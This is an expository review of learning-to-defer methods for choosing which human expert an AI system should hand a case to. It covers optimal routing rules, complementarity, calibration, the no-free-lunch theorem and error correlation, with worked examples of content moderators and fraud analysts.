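# Choosing Which Human Expert an AI System Should Consult: Complementary Skills in Human-AI Decisions

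## Background: deferring to a person, and to which person

Many organisations use AI systems to sort large numbers of cases, such as hospital scans, posts on online platforms or bank applications, and pass some of them to people. Researchers call the problem of deciding which cases to pass on *learning to defer*, and most of their early work assumed that a single person would receive them. In practice there are usually several people with different skills, so the benefit of passing on a case depends on who gets it.

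A bank's model flags an application for a new account as possible fraud, and any of nine analysts could review it. A wrong decision can leave an honest customer without an account or give one to a fraudster. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) simulated such a team. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), which presents a public dataset for testing deferral methods, describes what happens when the bank has no method for choosing among its analysts. The model flags the highest-scoring applications in each batch, the bank assigns these to analysts at random, and the analyst's decision is final. The bank accepts all other applications automatically.

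### What "ask a human" leaves open

Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022) point out in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* that a system with several experts must decide both when to defer and to whom. Random assignment is one way to choose the person. The rule or model that makes both decisions for each case is the *router* (many papers call it a rejector), and the people it can choose from are the *expert pool*.

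There is also the matter of what happens to the person's answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, sort most human-AI arrangements into three workflows:

- **Deferral** hands the case over, and the person's answer stands in place of the AI's. In content moderation, a model typically removes posts that are obviously prohibited and leaves the ambiguous ones to a moderator, who can draw on cultural context.
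- **Advice** shows the AI's output to a person who then makes the decision. A radiologist who consults image-analysis software before writing a diagnosis is working this way.
- **Pooling** collects several answers to the same case and combines them, by vote or by some weighted formula. Astronomers have identified supernovae by merging volunteers' classifications with those of a neural network.

The workflows can overlap. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), software narrows the list of possible labels for a case, and a selection rule picks which members of the pool to ask. Each of them chooses a label from the list, and a majority vote typically decides the answer. The system still has to choose whom to ask, but it chooses a group rather than one person.

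Each workflow has a drawback. Pooling takes up several people's time on one case, which Verma and colleagues consider sensible where an extra opinion costs next to nothing, but less so where each expert charges a fee. Deferral saves that time but discards information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) illustrates this with an artificial task that has four possible labels and two yes-or-no features, one visible only to the machine and the other only to the expert. Neither can always identify the label alone. Even an *oracle*, an imaginary router that picks a right answer whenever one is available, gets some cases wrong because each answer it can choose from is based on only one feature.

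A person advised by an AI can combine its output with their own judgment, but the output may sway them too much. Alves and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that showing experts a model's score changes how well they perform, by an amount that varies between people. The best person to hand a case to may therefore not be the best person to advise, since an analyst who is excellent alone may follow the score too readily.

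### What a combination has to beat

*Complementarity* means that a combination of people and AI does better than the *better single source*, which is whichever of the human side or the AI is more accurate alone over all cases. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the usual formal version. Let L be the average error on a set of cases whose true answers are known. The team achieves complementarity on that set if

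L(team) < min{ L(human), L(AI) }.

A model's help can make a person more accurate and still leave the two together less accurate than the model alone. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of scans, a model on 90%, and the doctor with the model's help on 86%. The hospital would make fewer errors by using the model alone, though there may be other good reasons to keep the doctor in charge, such as accountability.

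When there are several experts, the human baseline could be a randomly chosen expert or the best one, and the difference can be large. Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, trained a classifier and a router for pairs of radiologists looking for airspace opacity, a cloudiness of the lung, in chest X-rays. A panel of three radiologists had set the correct answers. For one pair, sending each image to either radiologist at random gave 89.5% accuracy, the classifier alone gave 83.1%, and the routed team reached 95.5%, six points above random assignment. But the better of the two radiologists scored 95.3% reading every image alone, so almost all of the gain came from preferring the stronger reader. In a more evenly matched pair, the team reached 90.4% against 88.8% for the better reader, which is a clearer case of people and software having complementary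 strengths.

The relevant comparison depends on staffing. If the stronger radiologist has time for every image, the hospital could use that radiologist for all of them, and the router for the first pair adds almost nothing. If the hospital has to spread the images around, the router should be compared with something closer to random assignment.

Complementarity is also a narrow measure. As Ferrario and colleagues stress, it is a yes-or-no property that analysts can establish only once they know the right answers. A tiny gain counts the same as a large one, regardless of how much staff time either takes. Two poor decision-makers can achieve it by doing slightly better together than either does alone, even if their joint decisions are still poor. An overall gain can also hide worse results for some group of people.

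### Accuracy on average and accuracy on the case at hand

A router needs each decision-maker's *conditional accuracy*, the probability of being right on cases with given features, and not just their average accuracy.

Suppose analyst A is right on 90% of flagged applications and analyst B on 80%. One application in five comes from someone with almost no credit history. A is right on only 60% of these (and so on 97.5% of the rest), while B is right on 85% of them. If the bank sends every application to A, it gets 90% right. If it sends the applicants with almost no credit history to B, even though B is less accurate overall, and the others to A, it gets 95% right.

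A real router has to estimate these probabilities. *Calibration* is how closely its stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. In an example from Verma and colleagues, a system that estimates an expert's chance of being correct at 0.7 for some input is calibrated if the expert is right on 70% of very similar inputs.

That definition depends heavily on what counts as "very similar." Nalisnick and colleagues define calibration relative to a way of dividing cases into groups, which can be as coarse as a single group containing every case. A router that put analyst A's chance of being right at 90% on every application would pass that coarsest test, but it would send every thin-history application to the wrong analyst. Calibration therefore helps in choosing a person only if it holds within groups fine enough to separate one expert's strengths from another's.

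Another difficulty is that experts often have information the router lacks. A doctor who has treated a patient for years knows things that are not in the record. Such knowledge is a large part of why asking a person is worthwhile, but it also makes it harder to predict from the record alone when that person will be right.

### Why there is usually a pool

The simplest reason to defer to more than one person is the number of cases. Alves and colleagues (2024) note that real systems produce more cases than one person can handle, and that teams work different schedules and take days off, so the people available change from one period to the next. Even an analyst who was better than every colleague on every type of application could not review them all.

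Experts also specialise. Hemmer and colleagues observe that in fast-moving fields such as medicine, experts find it increasingly hard to master everything even within a single specialty. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi report in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) that most working pipelines have several experts, to share the load and to cover different kinds of input. They add that each expert may have an area of expertise and also biases against particular groups of people.

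People with the same job title differ too, because of their training, experience and temperament. *FiFAR* surveys human decision-making and reports that experts differ in overall skill, with some less accurate than a model, and in how fairly they treat different groups. It also notes that the same person may decide similar cases very differently on different days. A router can learn that an analyst is weak on a type of application, but it has little basis for predicting erratic errors.

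### From the reject option to several experts

Chow, in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), derived an optimal rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input, that is, decline to answer. In the version that later researchers adopted, each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and the system answers only if it is confident enough that the expected penalty for an error is no larger. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for a rejection, the system answers when it is at least 80% confident. Raising this threshold reduces errors but increases rejections. Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, dealt with this trade-off in software that read hand-printed forms, where more rejections meant more typing for human transcribers. A survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021),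 *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguishes rejecting a case because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it looks unlike anything in the training data.

Neither ground depends on the person who receives the case. Using a fixed penalty for deferring amounts to assuming that this person is equally accurate on every case. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) dropped that assumption and coined the term "learning to defer". They replaced this penalty with the decision-maker's own error on each case, and proved that the reject option is the special case in which this error never varies. They give the example of a melanoma detector that performs badly on non-pigmented tumours. A reject rule would pass these tumours to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

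When the training objective includes the person's errors, training can adjust the model as well as the router to account for them. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, in *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020), trained models to be strong where people are weak, and tested the approach on classifying galaxies and detecting the spread of breast cancer. Computers cannot easily minimise a raw count of errors, so developers train on a smooth substitute, called a *surrogate loss*. The surrogate that Madras and colleagues used had no guarantee that minimising it would lead to the best division of labour. Mozannar and Sontag, in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), treated "defer" as an extra label and found a surrogate that does have this guarantee, called consistency.

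Keswani and colleagues extended deferral from one expert to a pool, with a router that picks one or more people, or the classifier itself, for each input. Hemmer and colleagues trained a classifier jointly with a router that chooses a single team member. In their tests on images with simulated experts, the earlier method tended to send cases to the best expert overall and did not improve when the experts' skills became more diverse, while theirs did. Verma and colleagues showed that Hemmer and colleagues' training objective was not consistent, and proposed two that are. Their best routing rule picks whichever of the AI and the experts is most likely to be right on a case.

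By 2023, researchers knew what a system should aim for when choosing among several experts, and they had training methods that reach that goal in principle. The methods were less ready for practical use, for example in a bank. Alves and colleagues (2024) object that these methods assume every expert has answered every training case, whereas a bank typically has only one analyst's decision per application. They also object that the methods don't limit how many cases each person receives. Others have since worked on routing cases to experts who were absent from the training data, and *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) traces this research.

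### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of evidence help show whether choosing the right person improves decisions. Theory can establish how much a router could gain if it knew everyone's conditional accuracy, and when no combination of two sources can beat the better one alone, but it can't establish how often those conditions hold. Researchers can test learning algorithms on past decisions to see whether a router can learn who is good at what from the amount of data an organisation is likely to have.

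Researchers can vary workloads, absences and the weight given to different errors in simulated teams, and see which assignment methods still work well. But they also choose the simulated experts' error patterns, so these tests don't show how much real colleagues differ. Records of decisions by judges and doctors can provide evidence of this, although a record usually contains only one person's decision on a case, not what a colleague would have decided.

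Controlled experiments can compare advice with deferral directly by assigning people to one or the other. In medical reader studies, many doctors interpret the same images, so researchers can work out how choosing different readers or pooling their answers differently would have changed the results. Screening programmes can test whether gains from these choices persist in routine care, with ordinary staffing and patients whose diagnoses are not yet known.

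## Theory: what each expert is worth, case by case

A router that had everyone's conditional accuracy could give each case to whoever was most likely to get it right, after allowing for the cost of asking them. The theory of deferring to several experts starts from this rule. It shows how much the rule helps, how fees and busy staff change it, and how much of the benefit is lost when the router has less information.

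### The best routing rule

Number the experts from 1 to J, and let 0 stand for the AI. The best router is

r*(x) = the j in {0, 1, …, J} with the largest p_j(x) − f_j, where p_j(x) = Pr(M_j = Y | X = x).

The variable x is the information the router has about the case, such as the text of a post or the pixels of a scan. Y is the right answer and M_j is the answer expert j would give, so p_j(x), the expert's conditional accuracy, is the probability that M_j equals Y given x. M_0 is the label the AI ranks as most probable. The fee f_j is the cost of asking expert j, as a fraction of the cost of a wrong decision. If a wrong decision costs £10 and a person's time costs £1, the fee is 0.1. The AI's fee, f_0, is zero.

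Without fees, this is the rule Verma and colleagues arrived at. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the AI's probabilities for the possible labels must add up to one, whereas five experts could all be 90% likely to be right on the same case, or all 10%. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) charges each deferral a weighted penalty for a wrong answer plus a fixed fee. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *When More Experts Hurt* that with a single expert and a fee of c, the expert's accuracy has to exceed the AI's by at least c to justify deferring.

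The proof starts from the fact that a router's overall accuracy is the average, over all cases, of the conditional accuracy of whoever gets each case. Sending one case to a different person changes only that case's contribution, so the router can maximise the average by maximising each contribution separately. The same argument works with fees. Leaving fees aside, the rule also can't do worse than the better single source, because always asking that source is one of the options it has to match. A router that doesn't know who is stronger on which cases can do worse, as a "no free lunch" theorem for human-AI collaboration shows.

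*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) lets the list of available experts change from case to case, so when some are off duty, the router chooses among the rest.

Even this rule uses only one answer per case. *To Ask or Not to Ask* describes an alternative that wastes less information. The expert supplies a missing fact, such as what a patient said about past illnesses, and a model combines it with the other information about the case.

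### An example with three types of case

An online platform has to decide whether reported posts break its rules. Half of the reports concern adverts, 30% quarrels between users and 20% political jokes. The platform has an AI and two moderators, and these invented figures give the percentage of posts that each would judge correctly:

| Type of post | Share of posts | AI | Moderator A | Moderator B |
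|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverts | 50% | 95% | 90% | 85% |
| Quarrels | 30% | 80% | 92% | 75% |
| Jokes | 20% | 60% | 65% | 90% |
| All posts | 100% | 83.5% | 85.6% | 83.0% |

With no fees, the best router leaves adverts to the AI, sends quarrels to A, and sends jokes to B. The team's accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 92 + 0.2 × 90 = 93.1%, which is 7.5 points better than A, the best of the three working alone.

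If the platform can afford only one moderator, B is the better choice. The AI reaches 89.5% with B and 88.1% with A, even though A has a higher average than the AI and B has the lowest average of all.

The reason is that a partner helps only on the cases they receive, and the router sends them only the cases on which they beat the AI. A partner's value is therefore the sum, over the types of case, of

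share of cases × max{ 0, partner's accuracy − AI's accuracy }.

A beats the AI by 12 points on quarrels and by 5 on jokes, for an overall gain of 0.3 × 12 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.6 points. B beats the AI only on jokes, but by 30 points, for an overall gain of 0.2 × 30 = 6.0 points. B's poor record on adverts doesn't matter, because B never sees one. A platform that ranked its moderators by overall accuracy would keep A, even though B adds more to the AI's accuracy.

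### Fees and limited time

If both moderators charge the same fee, the platform should keep asking A about quarrels as long as the fee is below 0.12, since A's advantage there is 12 points. Between 0.12 and 0.30, it should ask only B, about jokes, and accuracy drops to 89.5%. Above 0.30, the AI should decide everything, and accuracy drops to 83.5%. The platform makes more errors this way, but the fees for avoiding them would be higher than the cost of the errors.

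Unequal fees can also change who gets the case. If B charges 0.30 and A charges 0.02, the jokes should go to A, who is worth 0.65 − 0.02 = 0.63 on each joke, compared with 0.60 for either B or the AI.

Where cases differ more gradually than in this example, consultation tails off gradually too. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) reports a test in which a router consulted outside experts on every case when this was free. It consulted them on 75.3% of cases at a fee of 0.4, on 39.9% at 1.6 and on 13.7% at 3.2, and at 6.4 it stopped asking. (These fees are in the units of that task's prediction loss, so they aren't comparable with the moderators' fees.)

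Limits on people's time complicate the choice further, because cases compete for the same expert. Suppose asking is free but B has time for only half of the jokes. The other half go to A, who is next best at 65%, and the team's accuracy falls from 93.1% to 90.6%. Asking B instead of A raises the chance of a correct answer on each of these jokes by 25 percentage points. In general, an expert's time helps most on cases where their lead over the next best option is largest. These may not be the cases the expert is best at or the ones that are hardest for the AI.

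Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, prove a version of this for an AI and a human side that can take only a certain share of cases. The best policy passes on a case when the AI's expected loss exceeds the human's by more than a threshold, which is set just high enough to keep the human workload within the limit. If the AI works with moderator A alone, and A has time for 20% of posts, A should spend all of that time on quarrels, where A's lead over the AI is larger. The pair then reaches 85.9%. A router that sent A the posts on which the AI is least reliable would send jokes, where A is hardly any better than the AI, and the pair would reach only 84.5%.

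Okati and colleagues also warn against treating a group of people as one average person. If the right figure is 5 and two experts answer 0 and 10, their average is correct, but whichever expert gets the case will be off by 5. The calculation therefore has to use the errors in individual answers.

A limit can also be a queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that can pass questions to experts who are always right but slow. The best policy defers a question when the expected loss from an AI error exceeds the total loss from adding to the queue, including the extra waiting it causes for later questions. Suppose keeping one case waiting for one round is as bad as 0.01 errors, and the experts finish a case in half of the rounds. If nothing else arrives, the paper's formula implies that joining an empty queue is as bad as 0.02 errors, and joining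 a queue of 14 is as bad as 0.30. With 14 cases waiting, the AI should still defer a joke, on which it has a 40% chance of error, but not a quarrel, on which it has a 20% chance.

An AI that handles some cases can also free up experts' time for the rest. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) tested this on photographs of the retina, which doctors check for eye damage from diabetes. Doctors had an error rate of about 5.5% and an algorithm about 4%, so a comparison of averages favoured automating everything. Dividing the images between them brought the error rate down to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the images, but its error rate was far above its average on a small group. Giving the algorithm the easy images also let several doctors look at each of the others, so some of the improvement came from pooling doctors' opinions and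 not only from choosing who handled each image.

### What a second expert adds

Moderator A adds 4.6 points to the AI working alone, and B adds 6.0. Together they add 9.6, a point less than the sum. The missing point comes from the jokes. A is slightly better at them than the AI, but B is much better than both, so A's skill with jokes adds nothing once B is available. A therefore adds only 3.6 points when B is already in the pool, and B adds 5.0 when A is already there.

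A newcomer's contribution has the same formula as a partner's value, except that the newcomer has to beat the best member of the existing pool on each type of case. Adding members can raise the pool's best accuracy on a type but never lower it, so the same newcomer's contribution can shrink as the pool grows but never increase. How much it shrinks depends on how much the newcomer's strengths overlap with those of the added members. For example, a moderator C who is right on 88% of posts of every type would be more accurate overall than A, B or the AI, and would be the best choice to work alone. But C would add nothing to the pool, because on each type some member is already right more than 88% of the time.

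C would be valuable if the others were busy. If B can take only half of the jokes, C can take the rest, and the team reaches 92.9% instead of 90.6%. So experts with similar strengths are still useful as stand-ins for each other.

Diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity, also give a practical way to build a pool. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) study pools of language models rather than people. They measure a pool's coverage, which is how often at least one added model is right when a chosen first model is wrong. Adding models one at a time, always the one that covers the most remaining errors, achieves at least 63% of the coverage of the best possible pool of the same size.

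In theory an extra expert never does harm, since the router can ignore them. In practice, Liu and colleagues found that a larger pool can lower accuracy, because common training methods make the AI's own classifier worse as experts are added.

### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

The most that anyone could gain by choosing between a human's answer and an AI's depends on how often one is right when the other is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, who measured this with human raters, define two quantities:

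opportunity = Pr(human right, AI wrong)

risk = Pr(human wrong, AI right)

Since an oracle is right whenever either of the two is, its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity. It is also the human's accuracy plus the risk. So the oracle beats the AI by the opportunity and beats the human by the risk. The better single source is the one it beats by less, which means that

oracle's gain over the better single source = min{ opportunity, risk }.

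A low risk limits the gain because, if the human is almost never wrong where the AI is right, the organisation can give the human every case, and a router can improve little on that.

Calculating these quantities for the moderators requires an assumption about how their errors overlap with the AI's, and the simplest is that the errors are independent within each type of post. The AI is wrong on 40% of jokes and B is right on 90% of all jokes, so B is right and the AI wrong on 36% of them. Over all three types, the opportunity with B is 13.8% and the risk is 14.3%. The AI is therefore slightly more accurate than B overall, and the oracle is 13.8 points more accurate than the AI. With A, the opportunity is 13.0% and the risk is 10.9%, so A is more accurate than the AI, and the oracle's gain over A is 10.9 points.

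We can tell very little about the opportunity from average accuracies alone. The AI is wrong on 16.5% of posts and B on 17.0%, so the opportunity could be anywhere from zero, if B is wrong every time the AI is, to 16.5%, if they are never wrong on the same post.

### Why a real router falls short of the oracle

The best router gains 6.0 points from pairing the AI with B, less than half of the oracle's 13.8. About 7.2 of the 13.8 points come from jokes, 4.5 from quarrels and 2.1 from adverts. Sending all the jokes to B gains the 7.2 points but loses 1.2 on jokes that the AI would have judged correctly and B gets wrong. The router could gain the other 6.6 points only by sending B quarrels and adverts as well, but doing so would introduce more errors than it corrected. To do better, the router would need to identify the particular quarrels that B will get right and the AI wrong, which it can't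 do from the type of post alone.

The gap widens when the router has less information. Suppose it can recognise adverts but can't distinguish quarrels from jokes. Across quarrels and jokes together, the AI is right on 72.0% of posts, A on 81.2% and B on 81.0%, so the router should send all of these posts to A. The team of three then reaches 88.1% accuracy overall, the same as the AI and A without B, whereas B would add 5 points if the router could recognise jokes. If the router can't recognise adverts either, it should send everything to A, which gives 85.6% accuracy.

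Shihab and colleagues prove in general that a router that sees only a signal available before any model answers does at least as well as the best single model and no better than the oracle. It matches the oracle only if, for each value of the signal, one model is right whenever any of them is. In their tests on eight small language models and four sets of questions, the oracle beat the best single model by between 9.7 and 30.7 points. The best practical router recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gap.

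Part of the shortfall is luck, which no information about a case could remove. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives an extreme example. Ten models each have a 10% chance of getting a question right, independently of one another. An oracle that sees all ten answers finds a right one 65% of the time, but a router that has to choose one model beforehand can't do better than 10%.

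In the moderator example, if errors were independent, the oracle for all three would be 99.6% accurate, compared with 93.1% for the best router. But given only the accuracies in the table, the oracle's accuracy could be anywhere from 93.1% to 100%, depending on how the errors overlap. A large gap between a router and the oracle is therefore weak evidence that the router is bad.

Chen also estimated how much luck matters, using 30 answers per question from each of 11 language models. Assuming that the models' answers vary independently, even a router that knew every model's exact chance of success on every question would have scored 0.4 points below the oracle on a set of school mathematics problems, 3.5 on harder mathematics and 5.1 on graduate-level science. These gaps are small compared with those Shihab and colleagues found, which suggests that routers for language models fall short mostly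 because one can't tell from a question which model will answer it correctly. People may be less consistent than these models, in which case luck would account for more of the gap.

Better learning methods have helped only a little. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 ways of routing questions to language models and finds that many reach about the same accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data, larger text encoders and further fine-tuning added 1.24 points on average. The paper suggests giving routers evidence from a first attempt at the question, such as part of an answer or a confidence estimate. A human expert could similarly give a quick first impression, though that would use up some of the time routing is supposed to save.

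### Training an AI to complement people

Besides choosing a router, developers can change what the AI is good at. In the team of three, the AI decides only adverts, so its skill with quarrels and jokes doesn't affect the team's accuracy. Suppose its developers could raise its accuracy on adverts from 95% to 98%, but doing so would lower its accuracy to 70% on quarrels and 40% on jokes. Working alone, this specialised AI would be right on 78.0% of posts instead of 83.5%, but the team's accuracy would rise from 93.1% to 94.6%.

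Okati and colleagues explain when such an improvement is possible. Training a model for average accuracy produces a compromise in which the adjustments that would help some cases exactly cancel those that would help others. If people take over some of the cases, the remaining adjustments no longer cancel, and the developers can improve the model on the cases it keeps. The exception is when the adjustments for the cases people take had no net effect on the model.

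Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, examine how much this can matter. They compare staged training, which first makes the classifier as accurate as possible on average and then fits a router to it, with joint training, which fits both together. The answer depends on the classifier's VC dimension, d, a standard measure of how complicated a pattern a family of models can fit. For problems with two labels, they prove that some combination of data and expert always makes staged training's error rate at least 1/(d + 1) higher than joint training's. That is ten percentage points when d is 9 and one when d is 99. They also prove that, with well-chosen families of models, the gap is never more than the router's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. A classifier that can fit very complicated patterns can do well on adverts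 without losing accuracy on jokes, so specialising helps it less.

They illustrated this with small colour images in ten classes and a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the others. Joint training did better, though its lead shrank as the classifier got larger. But staged training did better when the expert had labelled only a small part of the data, because it could still train the classifier on all the images and needed the expert's answers only for the router. An organisation with a powerful model and few records of its experts' decisions therefore has less reason to train the classifier and router together.

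The other drawback of joint training is that the team can get fewer posts right when people are away. Alves and colleagues argue that joint training is unsuitable for real use because it makes the AI worst on the cases it would normally pass on. If both moderators are absent, the specialised AI gets 78.0% of posts right, 5.5 points fewer than the original. If only A is absent and B has time for both the quarrels and the jokes, the team gets 89.5% with either version of the AI. If B has time only for the jokes, the specialised AI has to judge the quarrels, and the team gets 88.0% instead of 89.5%.

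If the two moderators are always present or away together, the specialised AI still does better overall as long as they miss less than about 21% of the posts. Alves and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on every case and model the experts separately. They also cite a later proof that separate training can find a perfect division of labour whenever the available models allow one.

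## Theory: when combining people and AI cannot help

The best routing rule never does worse than the better single source, but it requires knowing everyone's conditional accuracy. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) proves that simpler rules that do without this knowledge cannot offer the same guarantee, even when the person and the AI are both well calibrated. One such rule is to follow whichever of the two is more confident on each case.

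### The no-free-lunch theorem

The theorem is about two or more decision-makers who each give a calibrated probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Working alone, each would say yes whenever their probability is above 50%. A strategy is a fixed rule that turns everyone's probabilities into a single yes or no, using no other information about the case. It might follow the most confident decision-maker, average the probabilities or take a majority vote.

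Peng and colleagues call a strategy reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate decision-maker, whatever the cases are like. This is a much weaker requirement than matching the most accurate one. Yet only strategies that always follow the same decision-maker are reliable, with an exception for complete certainty. Any other strategy, including every one that sometimes achieves complementarity, will be less accurate than all the decision-makers it combines on some set of cases.

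The following example applies their method of proof to a moderator and an AI judging 100 reported posts, 12 of which break the rules.

| Number of posts | Break the rules? | Moderator's probability | AI's probability | More confident source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 60% | 13% | AI, wrongly says no |
| 4 | No | 60% | 0% | AI, rightly says no |
| 40 | No | 0% | 13% | Moderator, rightly says no |
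| 6 | Yes | 13% | 60% | Moderator, wrongly says no |
| 4 | No | 0% | 60% | Moderator, rightly says no |
| 40 | No | 13% | 0% | AI, rightly says no |

Both sources are calibrated. For example, the moderator gives ten posts a 60% chance of breaking the rules, and six of them do. Each source alone makes ten errors, removing four harmless posts and missing six bad ones. But following the more confident source means clearing every post, which makes 12 errors, so the combination is right on 88% of posts, compared with 90% for each source alone. Averaging the probabilities produces the same 12 errors.

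The general proof works the same way. If a strategy doesn't always follow the same source, then for each source there is some set of probabilities at which the strategy overrules it. For each source, Peng and colleagues build a batch of cases in which overruling that source is always a mistake, and add other cases to keep every source calibrated. On this batch the strategy does worse than the overruled source and no better than any other. In the first 50 posts above, the strategy and the AI each make six errors, while the moderator makes four. In the other 50, the AI makes only four. When the batches are combined, the strategy does worse than every source.

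### Why the best routing rule escapes

Among the same 100 posts, a post breaks the rules exactly when one source gives 60% and the other gives 13%. If the platform had kept both sources' probabilities alongside the right answers, it could learn to follow the source that gives 60% in these cases, and would then get every post right.

The moderator's 60% is correct as an average over the ten posts, but every post the AI rates at 13% is harmful and every post it rates at 0% is harmless. On another platform, posts rated 60% by the moderator and 13% by the AI could all be harmless while both sources remained calibrated, and following the moderator would then be wrong every time. The best routing rule assumes knowledge of how often posts with each pair of ratings are harmful, which the theorem's strategies don't have.

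Certainty is the exception because no further information can change it. A calibrated source is never wrong when it gives a probability of 0% or 100%, so one source can safely make the decisions while another corrects only the errors it is certain about. Peng and colleagues give the example of sport, where officials sometimes leave line calls in tennis or offside calls in football to software when it is certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because the source may be right less often than that when the other source disagrees.

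The theorem covers only yes-or-no decisions scored by the number of errors, and doesn't obviously extend to questions with more possible answers. If the score is instead the squared error of the probability, averaging the sources' probabilities is always at least as good as using the worst source. The theorem also shows that bad cases exist without showing that they are common.

Peng and colleagues observe that methods with guarantees rely either on data about how the sources behave together or on independent errors. If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But nobody can guarantee that a person and an AI looking at the same case will make independent errors.

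### The arithmetic of shared errors

*Error correlation* measures how far two decision-makers go wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation is ρ, then

Pr(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂)).

For two people who are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The oracle fails only when both are wrong, so its accuracy falls quickly as they share more errors:

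| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one right | Oracle's accuracy | Accuracy if a router picks correctly in three-quarters of disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 96% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% | 88% | 84% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Tossing a coin whenever they disagree gives 80% in every row. A gain therefore requires both disagreements and a way to tell who is right.

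Unequal skill makes this harder. Suppose one source is right on 90% of cases and the other on 80%. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26% of cases, and the stronger source is right in 69% of those. A router must therefore choose correctly in more than 69% of disagreements to beat the stronger source alone. At an error correlation of 0.5, it must choose correctly in more than 86% of them, and even the oracle reaches only 92% accuracy overall. The highest correlation these two accuracies allow is 0.67. At that point the weaker source is wrong whenever the stronger one is, so choosing between them can't help.

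### Conditions for a gain

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a condition that needs no assumptions about where errors come from. Suppose the final decision always follows the person and the AI when they agree. The team is then more accurate than either alone if and only if it is right more than half the time when it sides with the person against the AI, and also more than half the time when it sides with the AI against the person. This is because the team's decisions differ from the AI's only when the team sides with the person, and from the person's only when it sides with the AI.

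In seven sets of clinical decisions, clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three sets, the final decisions were more accurate than both the clinicians' first answers and the AI's. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed were wrong more often than right. Radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer 440 times and were right 202 times. Their accuracy rose from 76% to 77% after they saw the AI's answers, but the AI's accuracy was 80%. These cases don't test the condition, since it essentially follows from how right and wrong decisions are counted. They do show that the teams failed to outperform the AI because of the disagreements in which clinicians kept their own answer.

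Predicting a gain in advance takes stronger assumptions. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, assume that each source has an underlying score for every possible label. The scores are normally distributed, with a higher average for the right label, and one source's scores may be correlated with the other's. A statistical model, fitted to cases with known answers, combines the two sources. Its accuracy rises with

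r = (1/σ) √((a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ²)),

where a_H and a_M are the strengths of the human's and the machine's signals, meaning how far the right label's average score stands above the others. The spread of the scores is σ, and ρ is now the correlation between scores, not between errors.

Steyvers and colleagues ask when a person and an AI together beat both a pair of people and a pair of AIs. On a task of classifying distorted photographs, they estimated score correlations of about 0.4 between a person and an AI, and about 0.7 between two people or two AIs. For a yes-or-no task and people who are right 80% of the time, these correlations imply that the mixed pair beats both of the others if the AI's accuracy is between about 75% and 86%. So an AI can be somewhat less accurate than a second person and still provide the more useful second opinion.

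The formula also applies to a pair of people, which is a different benchmark from the better single source. It implies that combining two signals helps unless their correlation, ρ, equals the weaker signal's strength divided by the stronger's. For equally strong signals this ratio is 1, so combining them helps at any correlation below 1, though the gain can be tiny. On yes-or-no questions, two sources that are each 80% accurate reach 88.3% together if their scores are uncorrelated, 83.4% at a correlation of 0.5 and 80.6% at 0.9. Even 88.3% is well below the oracle's 96%, because confidence is only a rough guide to who is right.

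Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim a stricter limit. They also assume normally distributed evidence, and they consider any rule that uses only the two answers and the confidence in each. They argue that no such rule can beat the better source once the error correlation reaches a threshold, which they put at 0.8 for two sources that are each right 80% of the time. Their theory does not cover discussions in which people come up with new answers.

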